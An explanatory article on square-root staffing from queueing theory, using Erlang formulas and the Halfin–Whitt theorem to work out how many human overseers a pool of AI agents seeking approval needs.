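# Square-root staffing: how many human overseers a growing number of AI agents needs

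## The staffing problem and the quantities that describe it

Square-root staffing is a rule from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, for deciding how many people a service needs on duty when requests arrive unpredictably. Under the rule, the service needs enough people to do the average amount of work, plus a safety margin proportional to the square root of that amount. Telephone engineers first used it to work out how many lines an exchange needed, and call centres later used it to decide how many people should answer the phones. The same problem now comes up in deciding how many humans should be available to AI agents, which are software systems that act on their own and sometimes stop to ask a human for help or approval.

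An insurance company might run a few hundred AI agents to process claims. Most of the time the agents work alone, but when one reaches a step that needs approval, such as paying out a large sum or deleting a customer's record, it stops and waits until a human overseer has read the request and answered it. The manager needs enough overseers on duty to keep claims from piling up while agents wait, but not so many that the company pays them to sit idle.

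Suppose the agents send 200 requests an hour and each request takes an overseer three minutes. That makes 600 minutes of work an hour. Ten overseers could do that much only if they were never idle, so more than ten are needed.

### Why ten overseers cannot do ten overseers' work

The agents make an average of 200 requests an hour, or ten every three minutes. If they ask independently of each other, 14 or more requests arrive in about 14% of three-minute windows, and six or fewer in about 13%. When few requests arrive, some overseers have nothing to do, and they can't use that idle time later. When many arrive, a queue forms. Ten overseers working without a break clear 200 requests an hour, which only keeps pace with new arrivals, so they have no spare capacity to work off the queue. The queue shrinks during some lulls, but overseers also lose time to idleness in lulls, so on average the backlog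 keeps growing for as long as requests keep coming. Nine overseers clear only 180 of every 200 requests, which leaves about 160 agents waiting after an eight-hour shift.

Lecture slides from Technion give an example of this for a larger pool. A call centre receives 1,599 calls an hour, each lasting 3 minutes 45 seconds on average, which is enough work to occupy just under 100 people full-time. With 100 people answering, the average wait is 59 minutes 33 seconds. With 101 it is 3 minutes 6 seconds, and with 105 it is 23 seconds and half the callers do not wait at all. If the staff stays at 100 but calls drop by less than 1%, to 1,585 an hour, the average wait falls to 3 minutes 34 seconds. A manager who staffs this close to the average workload cannot reliably predict the wait, because few demand forecasts are accurate to within 1%.

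### Load, headcount and utilisation

Five quantities describe the problem. The last column gives their values for the insurance company, if the manager settles on 13 overseers.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate | λ | Average number of requests reaching the whole pool per unit of time | 200 an hour |
| Handling time | 1/μ | Average time an overseer spends on one request | 3 minutes (μ = 20 an hour) |
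| Offered load | R = λ/μ | Average number of overseers kept busy if nobody ever waited | 10 |
| Headcount | s | Overseers on duty at the same time | 13 |
| Utilisation | ρ = R/s | Share of time an overseer is busy with requests | 77% |

The offered load has no unit because the hours cancel, although telephone engineers express it in erlangs, as in "10 erlangs". The safety margin is the headcount minus the load, s − R, which here is three people.

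Each of these quantities is easy to measure wrongly. *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003), a survey of call-centre research, describes the half-hourly reports that call-centre software produces. (In that literature, "agent" means the human on the phone, but this report always calls the humans servers or overseers.) The reports count calls received separately from calls answered. Planners have to calculate the load from calls received, because using calls answered would understate the load at an understaffed centre. Handling time includes the minutes the employee spends writing up the case after the call. For an overseer, it would also include reading the AI agent's log beforehand and recording the decision afterwards. The load also changes through the day, so planners compute a separate headcount for every half-hour, or 1,440 headcounts for a 30-day month in a centre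 that never closes.

Headcount is also much smaller than the number of people employed. Gans and colleagues describe a centre with an offered load of 95 that keeps 100 people on the phones and has 200 on its staff, each of whom spends half the working day taking calls. Utilisation is 95%, but no employee spends 95% of the day talking to customers. To get from headcount to staff, planners fit shifts to the headcount needed in each half-hour, then divide by a factor below one to allow for unplanned breaks, training, meetings and absence. Keeping 13 overseers on duty around the clock takes 13 × 168 = 2,184 hours a week. At 40 hours each, that requires 55 people, or 69 if a fifth of paid time goes to other things. In many call centres more than half the staff leave within a year, and recruiting and training a replacement can take two or three months.

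### The standard model

To find out how long requests wait with 11, 13 or 15 overseers, one needs a model of how they arrive and how long they take. The usual choice is the M/M/s queue, which rests on these assumptions:

- Requests arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate (a Poisson process).
- Handling times are independent and follow an exponential distribution: many short ones and a few long ones. With a mean of three minutes, 63% of requests take less than three minutes and 5% take more than nine. Exponential times also have no memory, so an overseer who has already spent ten minutes on a request is, on average, no nearer the end than one who has just opened it. Few real tasks behave like this, but the mathematics becomes much simpler.
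- The servers are identical, and any of them can take any request.
- Requests get their turn in order of arrival. The queue has room for all of them, and none gives up waiting.
- The pool has run at these rates for long enough that its starting state no longer matters.

Gans and colleagues call this the simplest and most widely used model in call centres, but say it is an oversimplification for many applications. For example, it ignores callers who hang up. A paused AI agent may wait longer than a caller would, but the model also assumes that requests for help are independent of one another, which is doubtful when hundreds of agents run the same software.

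What makes the model tractable is that a single number, the count of requests in the pool (waiting or in an overseer's hands), describes its whole state. The count goes up by one at rate λ. It goes down by one at rate μ times the number of busy overseers, which is kμ when k requests are present and k is at most s, and sμ beyond that. In the long run the count must step up from k − 1 to k as often as it steps down from k to k − 1. Write π(k) for the share of time with k requests present. Then

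π(k) = π(k − 1) × R/k for k up to s, and π(k) = π(k − 1) × ρ for k above s.

So beyond s each share is ρ times the one before. Such a series has a finite sum only if ρ is below 1, that is, only if s is greater than R, and this is the algebraic form of the trouble with ten overseers. If s does exceed R, adding up the shares from s onwards gives the proportion of time that every overseer is busy. Because requests arrive at random moments, it is also the proportion of requests that find every overseer busy. That proportion is the delay probability, and the expression for it is the Erlang C formula, here in the form that van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, print it, with R in place of their λ:

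C(s, R) = (Rˢ/s!) ÷ [ (1 − ρ)(1 + R + R²/2! + … + Rˢ⁻¹/(s − 1)!) + Rˢ/s! ]

A related formula covers a system with no queue at all, such as a bundle of telephone lines where a caller who finds every line in use hears a busy signal and goes away. The share of callers lost in this way is the Erlang B formula:

B(s, R) = (Rˢ/s!) ÷ (1 + R + R²/2! + … + Rˢ/s!)

Overseers do have a queue, so B is of no direct interest to the manager. It is useful because it is easy to compute, and because C follows from it in one step:

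C = B ÷ (1 − ρ + ρB)

The formulas as printed are awkward for big pools, since 171! is already too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. But if one divides the top and bottom of the Erlang B formula by the sum of all the terms below the last, what remains is a recursion that needs no factorials:

B(0) = 1, and B(s) = R × B(s − 1) ÷ (s + R × B(s − 1))

A spreadsheet column can do this calculation. For R = 10, B(1) = 10/11 = 0.909, B(2) = 0.820, B(11) = 0.1632, B(13) = 0.0843 and B(15) = 0.0365. With 13 overseers, ρ is 0.769, so the delay probability is 0.0843 ÷ (0.2308 + 0.0648) = 0.285.

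### How long requests wait

While every overseer is busy, the pool finishes sμ requests an hour and receives λ, so it gains on the queue at a rate of sμ − λ. A request that has to wait at all waits on average 1/(sμ − λ), which is the same as the handling time divided by the safety margin. The mean wait over all requests, including those that an overseer takes at once, is therefore

W = C × (1/μ) ÷ (s − R)

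For 13 overseers, the average wait is 0.285 × 3 minutes ÷ 3, or about 17 seconds. Among requests that have to wait, waiting times are also exponentially distributed, so the share of all requests that wait longer than T is C × e^(−(s − R)μT).

Under Little's law, L = λW, the average number of items in a system (L) equals the rate at which they arrive (λ) times the average time each spends there (W), provided the system does not fill up forever. For the queue, 200 requests an hour times 17 seconds gives an average of just under one waiting agent. For the overseers, 200 requests an hour times three minutes gives an average of ten busy people, which is the offered load R. The law does not require Poisson arrivals or exponential handling times, so R remains the right measure of average work even where the rest of the model fits poorly. A manager can also use the law to check her records. If there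 are 200 requests an hour and an average of seven agents in the queue, the mean wait must be 2.1 minutes.

These are the exact results of the model for the insurance company's load of 10:

| Overseers on duty | Utilisation | Delay probability | Mean wait, all requests | Mean wait of those that wait | Share waiting over a minute | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 2 min 3 s | 3 min | 49% | 6.8 |
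| 13 | 77% | 29% | 17 s | 1 min | 10% | 0.95 |
| 15 | 67% | 10% | 4 s | 36 s | 2% | 0.20 |

Going from 11 overseers to 13 cuts the mean wait to about a seventh. Adding two more, for a total of 15, saves only another 13 seconds and leaves the overseers idle a third of the time. Whether that saving is worth two salaries depends on what a stopped agent costs, which the model can't be used to determine. The 10% in the bottom row is rounded from 10.2%, which agrees with a table in the TU Eindhoven lecture slides *Queues in the Halfin-Whitt or QED regime*, where a load of 10 needs 16 servers to keep the delay probability within 10%.

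According to Gans and colleagues, call centres set their targets by the mean wait or by the share of calls answered within 20 or 30 seconds, and almost never track the delay probability, C. But both measures depend on C, which is also the subject of the theory of large pools.

### From Copenhagen to the call centre

The formulas are named after Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish mathematician who worked for the Copenhagen Telephone Company for twenty years. MacTutor's *Agner Krarup Erlang* traces the work to a 1909 paper in which he showed that telephone calls made at random follow the Poisson distribution and gave a partial solution for delays. His 1917 paper gave the formulas for lost calls and waiting times, which telephone companies in many countries soon used, including the British Post Office. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Erlang, Agner Krarup*, the same paper introduced "statistical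 equilibrium", the idea behind the long-run shares of time in the derivation above. In 1953, a Bell Labs paper, *Delay Curves for Calls Served at Random*, called the delay formula a classic and studied exchanges that picked waiting callers at random.

Erlang also found the square-root rule, which he described in "On the rational determination of the number of circuits", a paper dated 1924. Technion lists the paper as first published in 1948, in a volume of his life and works, and says the company had used the rule since 1913. According to a summary in Technion's *Erlang B/C/A in the QED Regime* (2002), the paper covered both lost and delayed calls, and in each case set the number of circuits equal to the load plus a multiple of the load's square root. Erlang supported this with tables and admitted that the company had long relied on the formula "without any absolute satisfactory statement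 of reasons".

The reasons for the square-root rule were worked out gradually. In 1930 Félix Pollaczek, studying queues with constant handling times, noticed that his approximation failed in what he considered the most important case, many lines running close to full use. According to TU Eindhoven, he proposed letting the spare share of capacity shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of lines, which amounts to Erlang's rule. In 1974 David Jagerman gave the limit for systems that turn calls away when all lines are busy. In 1981 Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt proved that, for pools with a queue, a square-root margin is the one that keeps the probability of delay steady, between zero and one, as the pool grows.

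Call-centre researchers then took up the theorem. In *Dimensioning large call centers*, Borst, Mandelbaum and Reiman (2000) still described the square-root principle as a long-existing rule of thumb, and set out to derive the size of the margin from the cost of staff and the cost of delay. Li and Goldberg (2017) treated the rule as well known in *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime*. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues listed other systems with the same structure, including airport check-in lines, hospital waiting rooms and cloud data centres.

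## Why the safety margin grows with the square root of the load

Thirteen overseers, including a safety margin of three, are enough for the insurance company while its offered load is 10. If the load grows to 1,000, the manager could keep three spare overseers, or keep the same ratio and put 300 spare overseers on every shift. Which choice is closer to the right number depends on how far the number of requests in the pool strays from its average, and on how that distance changes as the pool grows.

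### How much the number of busy overseers varies

Suppose for a moment that the company had an unlimited supply of overseers, so that no request ever waited. With k requests present, k overseers would be at work, and together they would finish requests at a rate of kμ however large k became. The relation π(k) = π(k − 1) × R/k, which in a real pool holds only up to k = s, would then hold for every k. Applying it repeatedly, starting from π(0), gives

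π(k) = e^(−R) × Rᵏ/k!

This is the Poisson distribution with mean R. Its variance equals its mean, so the number of busy overseers has a standard deviation of √R.

The square root comes from adding independent parts. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues point out that a Poisson variable with mean 100 behaves like the sum of 100 independent Poisson variables with mean 1. Each of those has a variance of 1, and variances of independent variables add, so the sum has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Because the parts vary independently, a surplus in some mostly offsets a shortfall in others. If they all rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be 100.

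As the load grows, the standard deviation rises but becomes a smaller share of the load. It is 3.2 overseers at a load of 10 (32%), 10 overseers at a load of 100 (10%), and 100 overseers at a load of 10,000 (1%).

For large R the Poisson distribution is close to a normal distribution, the bell curve. Write Φ(β) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most β. If the manager sets the headcount at s = R + β√R, the chance that the imaginary unlimited pool would have s or more overseers at work is roughly

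P(X ≥ s) ≈ 1 − Φ(β)

where X is the Poisson variable with mean R. The load has dropped out of the right-hand side. With β = 1 the chance is about 16%, whether the pool has 110 overseers for a load of 100 or 10,100 for a load of 10,000. To hold the chance of overflow fixed, the manager needs a margin of a fixed number of standard deviations, and one standard deviation is √R. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues credit Kolesar and Green with exploring this normal approximation as a tool for sizing capacity.

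### Why the normal approximation understates delay

The approximation's weak point is its assumption of an unlimited supply of overseers. Suppose the load is 100, 105 overseers are on duty, and 120 requests are present. In the time it takes to handle one request, an unlimited pool would finish about 120 requests while 100 new ones arrived, so the number present would fall by about 20. In the real pool, only 105 requests are being handled while 15 wait, so the number falls by only about five. Crowded periods therefore last longer than the approximation assumes, and more requests arrive during them and have to wait.

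The normal approximation remains inaccurate as the pool grows. For β = 0.5, it gives a delay probability of 31%, but the true value in a large pool is 50%. For β = 2, it gives 2.3% and the true value is 2.7%. The gap is smaller because queues seldom form.

The error in headcount is modest but grows with the load. A manager who wants at most 10% of requests to wait would read β = 1.28 from a normal table and schedule 113 overseers for a load of 100, or 1,041 for a load of 1,000. TU Eindhoven gives the exact requirements as 115 and 1,046. With the manager's numbers, 13% to 14% of requests would wait. The approximation has the right form, the load plus a multiple of its square root, but the multiple is too small.

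### Three ways of growing

Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues compare three rules for adding capacity as the load rises. The margin can stay constant (s = R + β), grow with the square root of the load (s = R + β√R), or grow in proportion to the load (s = R + βR). The table shows the results of each rule with β = 0.5 for the insurance company, whose requests take three minutes each, with every headcount rounded up. Loads of 10, 100 and 1,000 correspond to 200, 2,000 and 20,000 requests an hour. The Erlang C formula gives the exact delay probabilities and waits.

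| Margin | Load | Overseers | Utilisation | Delay probability | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 11 | 90.9% | 68% | 2 min 3 s |
| Constant | 100 | 101 | 99.0% | 88% | 2 min 39 s |
| Constant | 1,000 | 1,001 | 99.9% | 96% | 2 min 53 s |
| Square root | 10 | 12 | 83.3% | 45% | 40 s |
| Square root | 100 | 105 | 95.2% | 52% | 19 s |
| Square root | 1,000 | 1,016 | 98.4% | 50% | 6 s |
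| Proportional | 10 | 15 | 66.7% | 10% | 4 s |
| Proportional | 100 | 150 | 66.7% | 0.0002% | practically zero |
| Proportional | 1,000 | 1,500 | 66.7% | practically zero | practically zero |

With a constant margin, nearly everyone ends up waiting as the load grows. Queueing theorists call this the efficiency-driven regime because the staff are almost never idle. The mean wait rises towards the handling time divided by the margin, which is the full three minutes with one spare overseer. Technion's lecture slides *QED (QD, ED) Queues* work through a similar case with six-minute calls and one spare server. The mean wait is 2 minutes at a load of 1, 5 minutes 18 seconds at a load of 100 and 5 minutes 45 seconds at a load of 900, and it approaches six minutes as the load increases further. A six-minute wait might be tolerable, but if one of the 901 people goes home, capacity only equals the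 load and the queue grows without limit.

With a proportional margin, known as the quality-driven regime, almost no requests wait, but a third of the payroll goes on idle time at every size. A smaller proportional margin also nearly eliminates waiting, but at a somewhat larger load. Suppose a manager has 12 overseers for a load of 10 and keeps that ratio. At a load of 1,000 she has 1,200 people on duty, and about one request in two billion has to wait. With 1,016 people, half the requests would wait, for an average of 11 seconds. Removing those waits is unlikely to justify another 184 people on every shift for any approval queue.

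The square-root margin falls between the two. Utilisation climbs towards 100%, as it does with a constant margin, but the delay probability stays near one half and the mean wait falls. The 45% at a load of 10 is an effect of rounding, because 12 overseers give a margin multiple of 0.63. This is called the quality-and-efficiency-driven (QED) or Halfin–Whitt regime. Kumar and Randhawa (2010) describe its economy of scale in *Exploiting Market Size in Service Systems*: when demand grows fourfold, the safety capacity only doubles, and customers still wait less than before.

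Before 1981, theorists had limit theorems for two extreme cases. They either fixed the number of servers and let utilisation approach 100%, or fixed utilisation and let the number of servers grow. In *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers*, Halfin and Whitt objected that neither case describes a typical working system, because a new arrival is almost certain to wait in the first limit and almost certain not to in the second. They instead fixed the probability of delay and asked how capacity had to grow with the load. Their numerical comparisons indicated that the resulting approximation was better than the earlier ones for large pools of servers at ordinary loads.

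### The Halfin–Whitt theorem

Let the load R and the headcount s grow together without limit. The theorem has two parts. The delay probability C(s, R) tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1 if and only if

(1 − ρ)√s → β for some positive number β,

and in that case the limit is

g(β) = 1 ÷ (1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β))

Here φ(β) = e^(−β²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard bell curve at β.

The condition is the square-root rule in another form. Since 1 − ρ = (s − R)/s, the left-hand side equals (s − R)/√s, the safety margin divided by the square root of the headcount. The margin multiple is the safety margin divided by the square root of the load instead, but as utilisation tends to 1, so does the ratio of headcount to load, and the two versions therefore have the same limit. Technion lists the equivalent statements by who would use them. For a manager, the headcount is about R + β√R; for the servers,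 the idle share is about β/√s; and for customers who have to wait, the average wait is about 1/(μβ√s).

| Margin multiple β | Normal approximation, 1 − Φ(β) | Halfin–Whitt limit, g(β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.223 |
| 1.5 | 0.067 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.027 |

For example, at β = 1 the bell curve has height φ(1) = 0.242 and the area under it to the left of 1 is Φ(1) = 0.841, so g(1) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.841/0.242) = 0.223. As β rises from 0, g(β) falls steadily from 1 towards 0, so every delay probability between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one margin multiple. *On the steady-state probability of delay and large negative deviations* (2013) describes this curve as quantifying the trade-off between utilisation and quality of service. At a load of 100, the exact delay probabilities are still up to one and a half percentage points above those in the table.

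### A proof in steps

The proof needs only the Erlang B and C formulas, the central limit theorem, and Stirling's approximation for factorials. Much the same proof appears in the survey by van Leeuwaarden and colleagues and in the Technion notes.

**From C to B.** Turning both sides of C = B ÷ (1 − ρ + ρB) upside down gives

1/C = ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

Under the theorem's condition, ρ tends to 1, so the limit of C depends on the last term. The numerator of that term shrinks like β/√s. If B shrinks at the same rate, the ratio approaches a finite number, and so does C.

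**From B to the Poisson distribution.** Multiply the top and bottom of the Erlang B formula by e^(−R). The top becomes the Poisson probability of exactly s, and the bottom becomes the Poisson probability of s or fewer:

B = P(X = s) ÷ P(X ≤ s)

By the central limit theorem, (X − R)/√R approaches a standard normal variable. The event X ≤ s is the same as (X − R)/√R ≤ (s − R)/√R, and the right-hand side tends to β. The denominator, P(X ≤ s), therefore tends to Φ(β).

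**The top.** The central limit theorem is too coarse to give the probability of a single value without more argument, but Stirling's formula gives it directly. For large s, s! is close to √(2πs) × (s/e)ˢ. Putting this into P(X = s) = e^(−R)Rˢ/s! and writing R = ρs gives

P(X = s) ≈ 1/√(2πs) × e^(s(1 − ρ + ln ρ))

When ρ is close to 1, ln ρ is −(1 − ρ) − (1 − ρ)²/2 plus smaller terms. The first term cancels the 1 − ρ in the exponent, leaving −s(1 − ρ)²/2, which tends to −β²/2. The next term is of order s(1 − ρ)³, or β³/√s, and tends to 0. Therefore √s × P(X = s) tends to e^(−β²/2)/√(2π), which is φ(β).

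**Putting them together.** Dividing the top by the bottom, √s × B tends to φ(β)/Φ(β). This is Jagerman's 1974 limit for systems without a queue. At a load of 100 with 105 servers, B is 0.0483 and √s × B is 0.49, against a limiting value of 0.51. The last term in the formula for 1/C is then

(1 − ρ)/B = (1 − ρ)√s ÷ (√s × B) → β ÷ (φ(β)/Φ(β)) = βΦ(β)/φ(β)

Adding ρ, which tends to 1, gives 1/C → 1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β). That is the stated limit.

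The delay probability approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1 only if the margin grows in proportion to √R. For a given load, adding a server lowers the delay probability. If the margin grows more slowly than √R, it eventually drops below ε√R for any small ε > 0, so the delay probability eventually exceeds any value below g(ε). Since g(ε) approaches 1 as ε shrinks, the delay probability also approaches 1. If the margin grows faster than √R, it eventually exceeds K√R for every K, and the same comparison shows that the delay probability approaches 0. In the remaining case, the ratio of the margin to √R keeps fluctuating between two values, so the delay probability fluctuates too and has no limit.

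*Some Asymptotic Properties of the Erlang-C Formula in Many-Server Limiting Regimes* (Gopalakrishnan and Zhong, 2023) uses this comparison to cover every margin that grows more slowly than the load, including those between the three standard regimes, such as R^0.4 and R^0.6. At a load of 1,000, R^0.4 is about 16 overseers and R^0.6 about 63, or 0.5 and 2 times the square root of the load. At a load of one million, the multiples are 0.25 and 4. By the formula for g, about 72% of requests would then wait with the smaller margin and about four in 100,000 with the larger. So in pools of realistic size, the change between regimes is gradual, even though the theorem separates them sharply. A manager who uses a slightly wrong power of R will not notice much until her pool has grown many times over.

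### Busy spells and quiet spells

The algebra doesn't make entirely clear why the delay probability settles at a value between 0 and 1. Technion gives a more physical reason. At any moment the pool is either in a busy spell, with every overseer occupied, or in a quiet spell, with at least one free. A busy spell starts when a request takes the last free overseer and ends when an overseer finishes a request and finds nothing waiting. The delay probability is the share of time the pool spends in busy spells.

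With a square-root margin, the average busy spell lasts the handling time divided by β√s, which is also the mean wait of the requests that have to wait. The average quiet spell lasts about the handling time divided by the product of √s and φ(β)/Φ(β). Both shorten in proportion to 1/√s, so their ratio and the delay probability stay the same. With 105 overseers for a load of 100, the insurance company would have busy spells averaging 36 seconds and quiet spells averaging 34. With 1,016 overseers for a load of 1,000, both would average 11 seconds.

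Under the other growth rules, the two lengths change at different rates. With one spare overseer, busy spells average three minutes at any load, while quiet spells shrink from an average of 24 seconds at a load of 100 to seven seconds at a load of 1,000. With 150 overseers for a load of 100, busy spells average less than four seconds and quiet spells about three weeks.

### Waits shrink while queues lengthen

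Put g(β) for the delay probability and β√R for the margin in the formula for the mean wait, and the result for a large pool is

W ≈ (g(β)/β) × (1/μ)/√R

Headcount s and load R are nearly equal here, so either √s or √R works. For β = 0.5, g(β)/β is almost exactly 1, so the mean wait is approximately the handling time divided by √R. Three-minute requests wait 18 seconds on average at a load of 100, just under six seconds at 1,000, and just under two seconds at 10,000. A hundredfold increase in load cuts the wait to a tenth. By Technion's rule of thumb, the average wait in pools of several hundred servers is an order of magnitude shorter than the average service time.

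Little's law then gives the average number of requests waiting:

L = λW ≈ (g(β)/β) × √R

The queue gets longer as the pool grows. With β = 0.5, it averages about 10 requests at a load of 100 and 32 at a load of 1,000. Each request still waits less time in the bigger pool, because that pool works through its queue faster. A pool of 1,016 overseers finishes more than five requests a second, so a request that joins behind 31 others waits about six seconds. In the pool of 105, a request behind 10 others waits about 19 seconds. An alarm that goes off when 30 requests are waiting would indicate a problem in the smaller pool, but in the larger one it would go off during normal operation.

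These rates do not require exponential handling times. *Steady-state analysis of a multi-server queue in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (Gamarnik and Momčilović, 2007) proves that when handling times take finitely many values, the queue still grows as √s and the wait still shrinks as 1/√s, although the constants change.

The average wait doesn't show how unevenly waiting is spread across requests. In a large pool with β = 0.5, half the requests don't wait at all, and the rest have exponentially distributed waits. While every overseer is busy, the pool works like one very fast server that finishes requests at a rate of sμ. A request that has to wait has j others ahead of it in the queue with probability (1 − ρ)ρʲ, and it then needs j + 1 completions before its turn. Each completion takes an exponential time, and the sum of this geometrically distributed number of exponential times is also exponential.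 Its rate is sμ(1 − ρ), or μ(s − R), so the mean wait for these requests is 1/(μβ√R).

Long waits are rare enough to plan for. Among requests that have to wait, about 5% wait more than three times the average. With 1,016 overseers, that average is 11 seconds, and one in 20 of these requests, or one in 40 of all requests, waits longer than 34 seconds.

### The pool in the limit

So far the results describe long-run averages. Halfin and Whitt also showed what the number of requests looks like as it moves from minute to minute. Write Q(t) for the number in the pool at time t, waiting or in an overseer's hands. Since Q(t) hovers around the headcount and strays from it by amounts of the order of √s, the natural quantity to follow is

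X(t) = (Q(t) − s)/√s

When X is above zero, every overseer is busy and X measures the queue. When X is below zero, nobody is waiting and −X measures the number of idle overseers. We measure time in units of one handling time, so μ = 1 and the arrival rate equals R.

When there is a queue, requests arrive at rate R and leave at rate s, however long the queue is. The average change in X per unit of time, its drift, is therefore (R − s)/√s, which tends to −β. In the pool of 1,016, a queue of 10 and a queue of 100 both shrink by an average of 16 requests per handling time.

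When some overseers are idle, X is negative, so only s + X√s overseers are working and requests leave at that lower rate. The drift becomes (R − s − X√s)/√s, which tends to −β − X. This is zero at X = −β, where the number of busy overseers is about s − β√s, or roughly R. Elsewhere, the drift moves the process back toward that point, more strongly the farther away it is. If only 970 overseers are busy at a load of 1,000, then 1,000 requests arrive per handling time and 970 leave, so the number of busy overseers rises by 30. At 940 it would rise by 60.

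Around these average movements the process jitters. In each unit of time there are about s arrivals and about s departures, each of which shifts X by 1/√s. Each shift contributes 1/s to the variance, and 2s of them contribute 2. As the pool grows the steps become smaller and more frequent, and the path comes to resemble a continuous random curve, the Halfin–Whitt diffusion, with

- drift −β and variance 2 per unit of time above zero,
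- drift −β − x and variance 2 per unit of time below zero.

The upper half is Brownian motion with a constant downward drift, which is also the limit for a single busy server. The lower half is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the standard model of random motion with a spring-like pull toward its mean, which is also the limit for a pool with unlimited servers. *Understanding the Efficiency of Multi-Server Service Systems* uses the same split in its approximation, taking the probability of delay from an unlimited pool and how long delayed customers wait from a single server.

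The limit gives a second route to g(β). In the long run, the density of the process at a point x above zero is proportional to e^(−βx), the exponential tail of the queue. Below zero it is proportional to φ(x + β), a bell curve centred on −β. The two pieces must meet at zero. If both have height 1 there, the area under the upper piece is 1/β and the area under the lower piece is Φ(β)/φ(β). The share of the total that lies above zero is

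(1/β) ÷ (1/β + Φ(β)/φ(β)) = 1 ÷ (1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β)) = g(β)

This also gives the exact error in the normal approximation. In an unlimited pool, the bell curve would continue above zero, with an area there of (1 − Φ(β))/φ(β). For β = 0.5 that area is 0.88, whereas the exponential piece has an area of 2. The area below zero is 1.96 in both cases, so the share above zero is 0.88/2.84, or 31%, for the unlimited pool and 2/3.96, or 50%, for the real one. The area under the normal tail is smaller than the exponential area, 1/β, for every positive β, so the normal approximation is always too optimistic.

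The diffusion also shows that a larger pool has no advantage in recovering from congestion. Time in the limit is measured in handling times, and neither the drift nor the variance depends on s. A queue of √s requests therefore takes about 1/β handling times to clear. With β = 0.5 and three-minute requests, that is about six minutes for a queue of 10 in the pool of 105 or a queue of 32 in the pool of 1,016. Most busy spells end much sooner, after a handful of requests. When a queue of √s does form, each request waits less time in the larger pool, even though the congestion lasts just as long.

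## Choosing the size of the margin

The Halfin–Whitt theorem gives one delay probability for each margin multiple β, but the manager has to choose β. She can base her choice on how many requests may wait, how long they may wait, or what waiting costs compared with staff. Each basis requires a different calculation to find β.

Suppose the insurance company has grown tenfold. Its agents now send 2,000 requests an hour, and each request still takes an overseer three minutes. The offered load is 100, its square root is 10, and each increase of 0.1 in β adds one overseer.

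### A ceiling on the delay probability

If the manager wants at most a share ε of requests to wait, she solves

g(β) = ε

and rounds R + β√R up to a whole number. The equation has no neat solution, but a spreadsheet finds the answer by trial and error. For a ceiling of 20%, β is 1.06 and the rule gives 110.6, or 111 overseers. The table compares the rule with the Erlang C formula for several ceilings.

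| Ceiling on delay probability | β | Overseers by the rule | Overseers by Erlang C | True delay probability with the rule's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 106 | 106 | 44.6% |
| 20% | 1.06 | 111 | 111 | 19.98% |
| 10% | 1.42 | 115 | 115 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 1.74 | 118 | 119 | 5.2% |
| 1% | 2.37 | 124 | 125 | 1.3% |

Lowering the ceiling from 20% to 1% takes only 14 more overseers, or about 13% more staff, because g falls almost as fast as the tail of a bell curve.

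Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues plotted the rule's headcount against the exact one for several loads. The two agreed at almost every ceiling on the delay probability and never differed by more than one server, even at very small loads. The gap can be larger when the ceiling is extremely strict. To keep the delay probability within 0.15% at a load of 100, the rule gives 130 overseers and the Erlang C formula gives 132.

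The weakness of this procedure is that it counts a two-second wait the same as a ten-minute one. With 111 overseers, a fifth of requests wait, but the average wait among them is only 16 seconds. A caller might notice that delay, but whether it matters for a paused AI agent depends on what other work the pause delays.

### A deadline

A manager who only minds long waits can set a limit T and choose the share of requests that may exceed it. In a large pool that share is approximately

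P(wait > T) ≈ g(β) × e^(−β√R × μT)

This is the standard model's formula for long waits, with g(β) in place of C and β√R in place of the safety margin.

If the limit is one minute and requests take three minutes, μT is 1/3. With β = 1, the second factor is e^(−10/3), or 0.036. Multiplying it by g(1) = 0.223 gives 0.8% as the share of requests that wait more than a minute. The exact figure for 110 overseers is 0.85%. The manager can also fix the share and solve for β. If at most 1% of requests may wait more than a minute, β is about 0.96 and she again needs 110 overseers. With 109, the share would be 1.4%.

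A call-centre target such as answering 80% of requests within 20 seconds works the same way. Here μT is 1/9, β is 0.64, and the manager needs 107 overseers. To cap the mean wait, the manager needs only the earlier formula, W ≈ (g(β)/β) × (1/μ)/√R. For a mean of ten seconds, β is 0.68, which also gives 107 overseers.

When the deadline is long, the number of spare overseers matters, not their ratio to √R, because the exponent β√R × μT is the safety margin times μT. If overseers must open all but one in a thousand requests within ten minutes, three spare overseers are enough at any load. Even if every request had to wait, only e^(−10) of them, about one in 22,000, would wait more than ten minutes.

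A fixed deadline therefore does not require a square-root margin as the pool grows. It puts the pool in the efficiency-driven regime, where a small forecasting error can overload the overseers. At a load of 1,000, three spare overseers cover an error of only 0.3%, so the manager would want a bigger margin whatever the deadline.

### A price on waiting

Both procedures above require a target but don't specify how to choose it. If the manager can put a price on an agent's waiting time, she can derive the margin from that price.

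Let k be the cost of one overseer-hour divided by the cost of one agent-hour spent waiting. If overseers cost $40 an hour and a stopped agent costs the company $40 an hour in delayed claims, k is 1. If a stopped agent costs only $4 an hour, k is 10. Measured in agent-hours of waiting, the pool costs ks + L per hour, where L is the average number of agents in the queue. The company has to pay for R overseers in any case, so the part she can influence is k(s − R) + L. Putting β√R for the margin and (g(β)/β) × √R for the queue, then dividing by √R, leaves

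kβ + g(β)/β

She needs the β that makes this sum as small as possible. The first term rises with β and the second falls. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues note that the sum is strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum. At k = 1, the minimum is at a β of about 0.84. The rule then gives 108.4, which she rounds to the nearest whole number, 108, because she has no ceiling to stay under.

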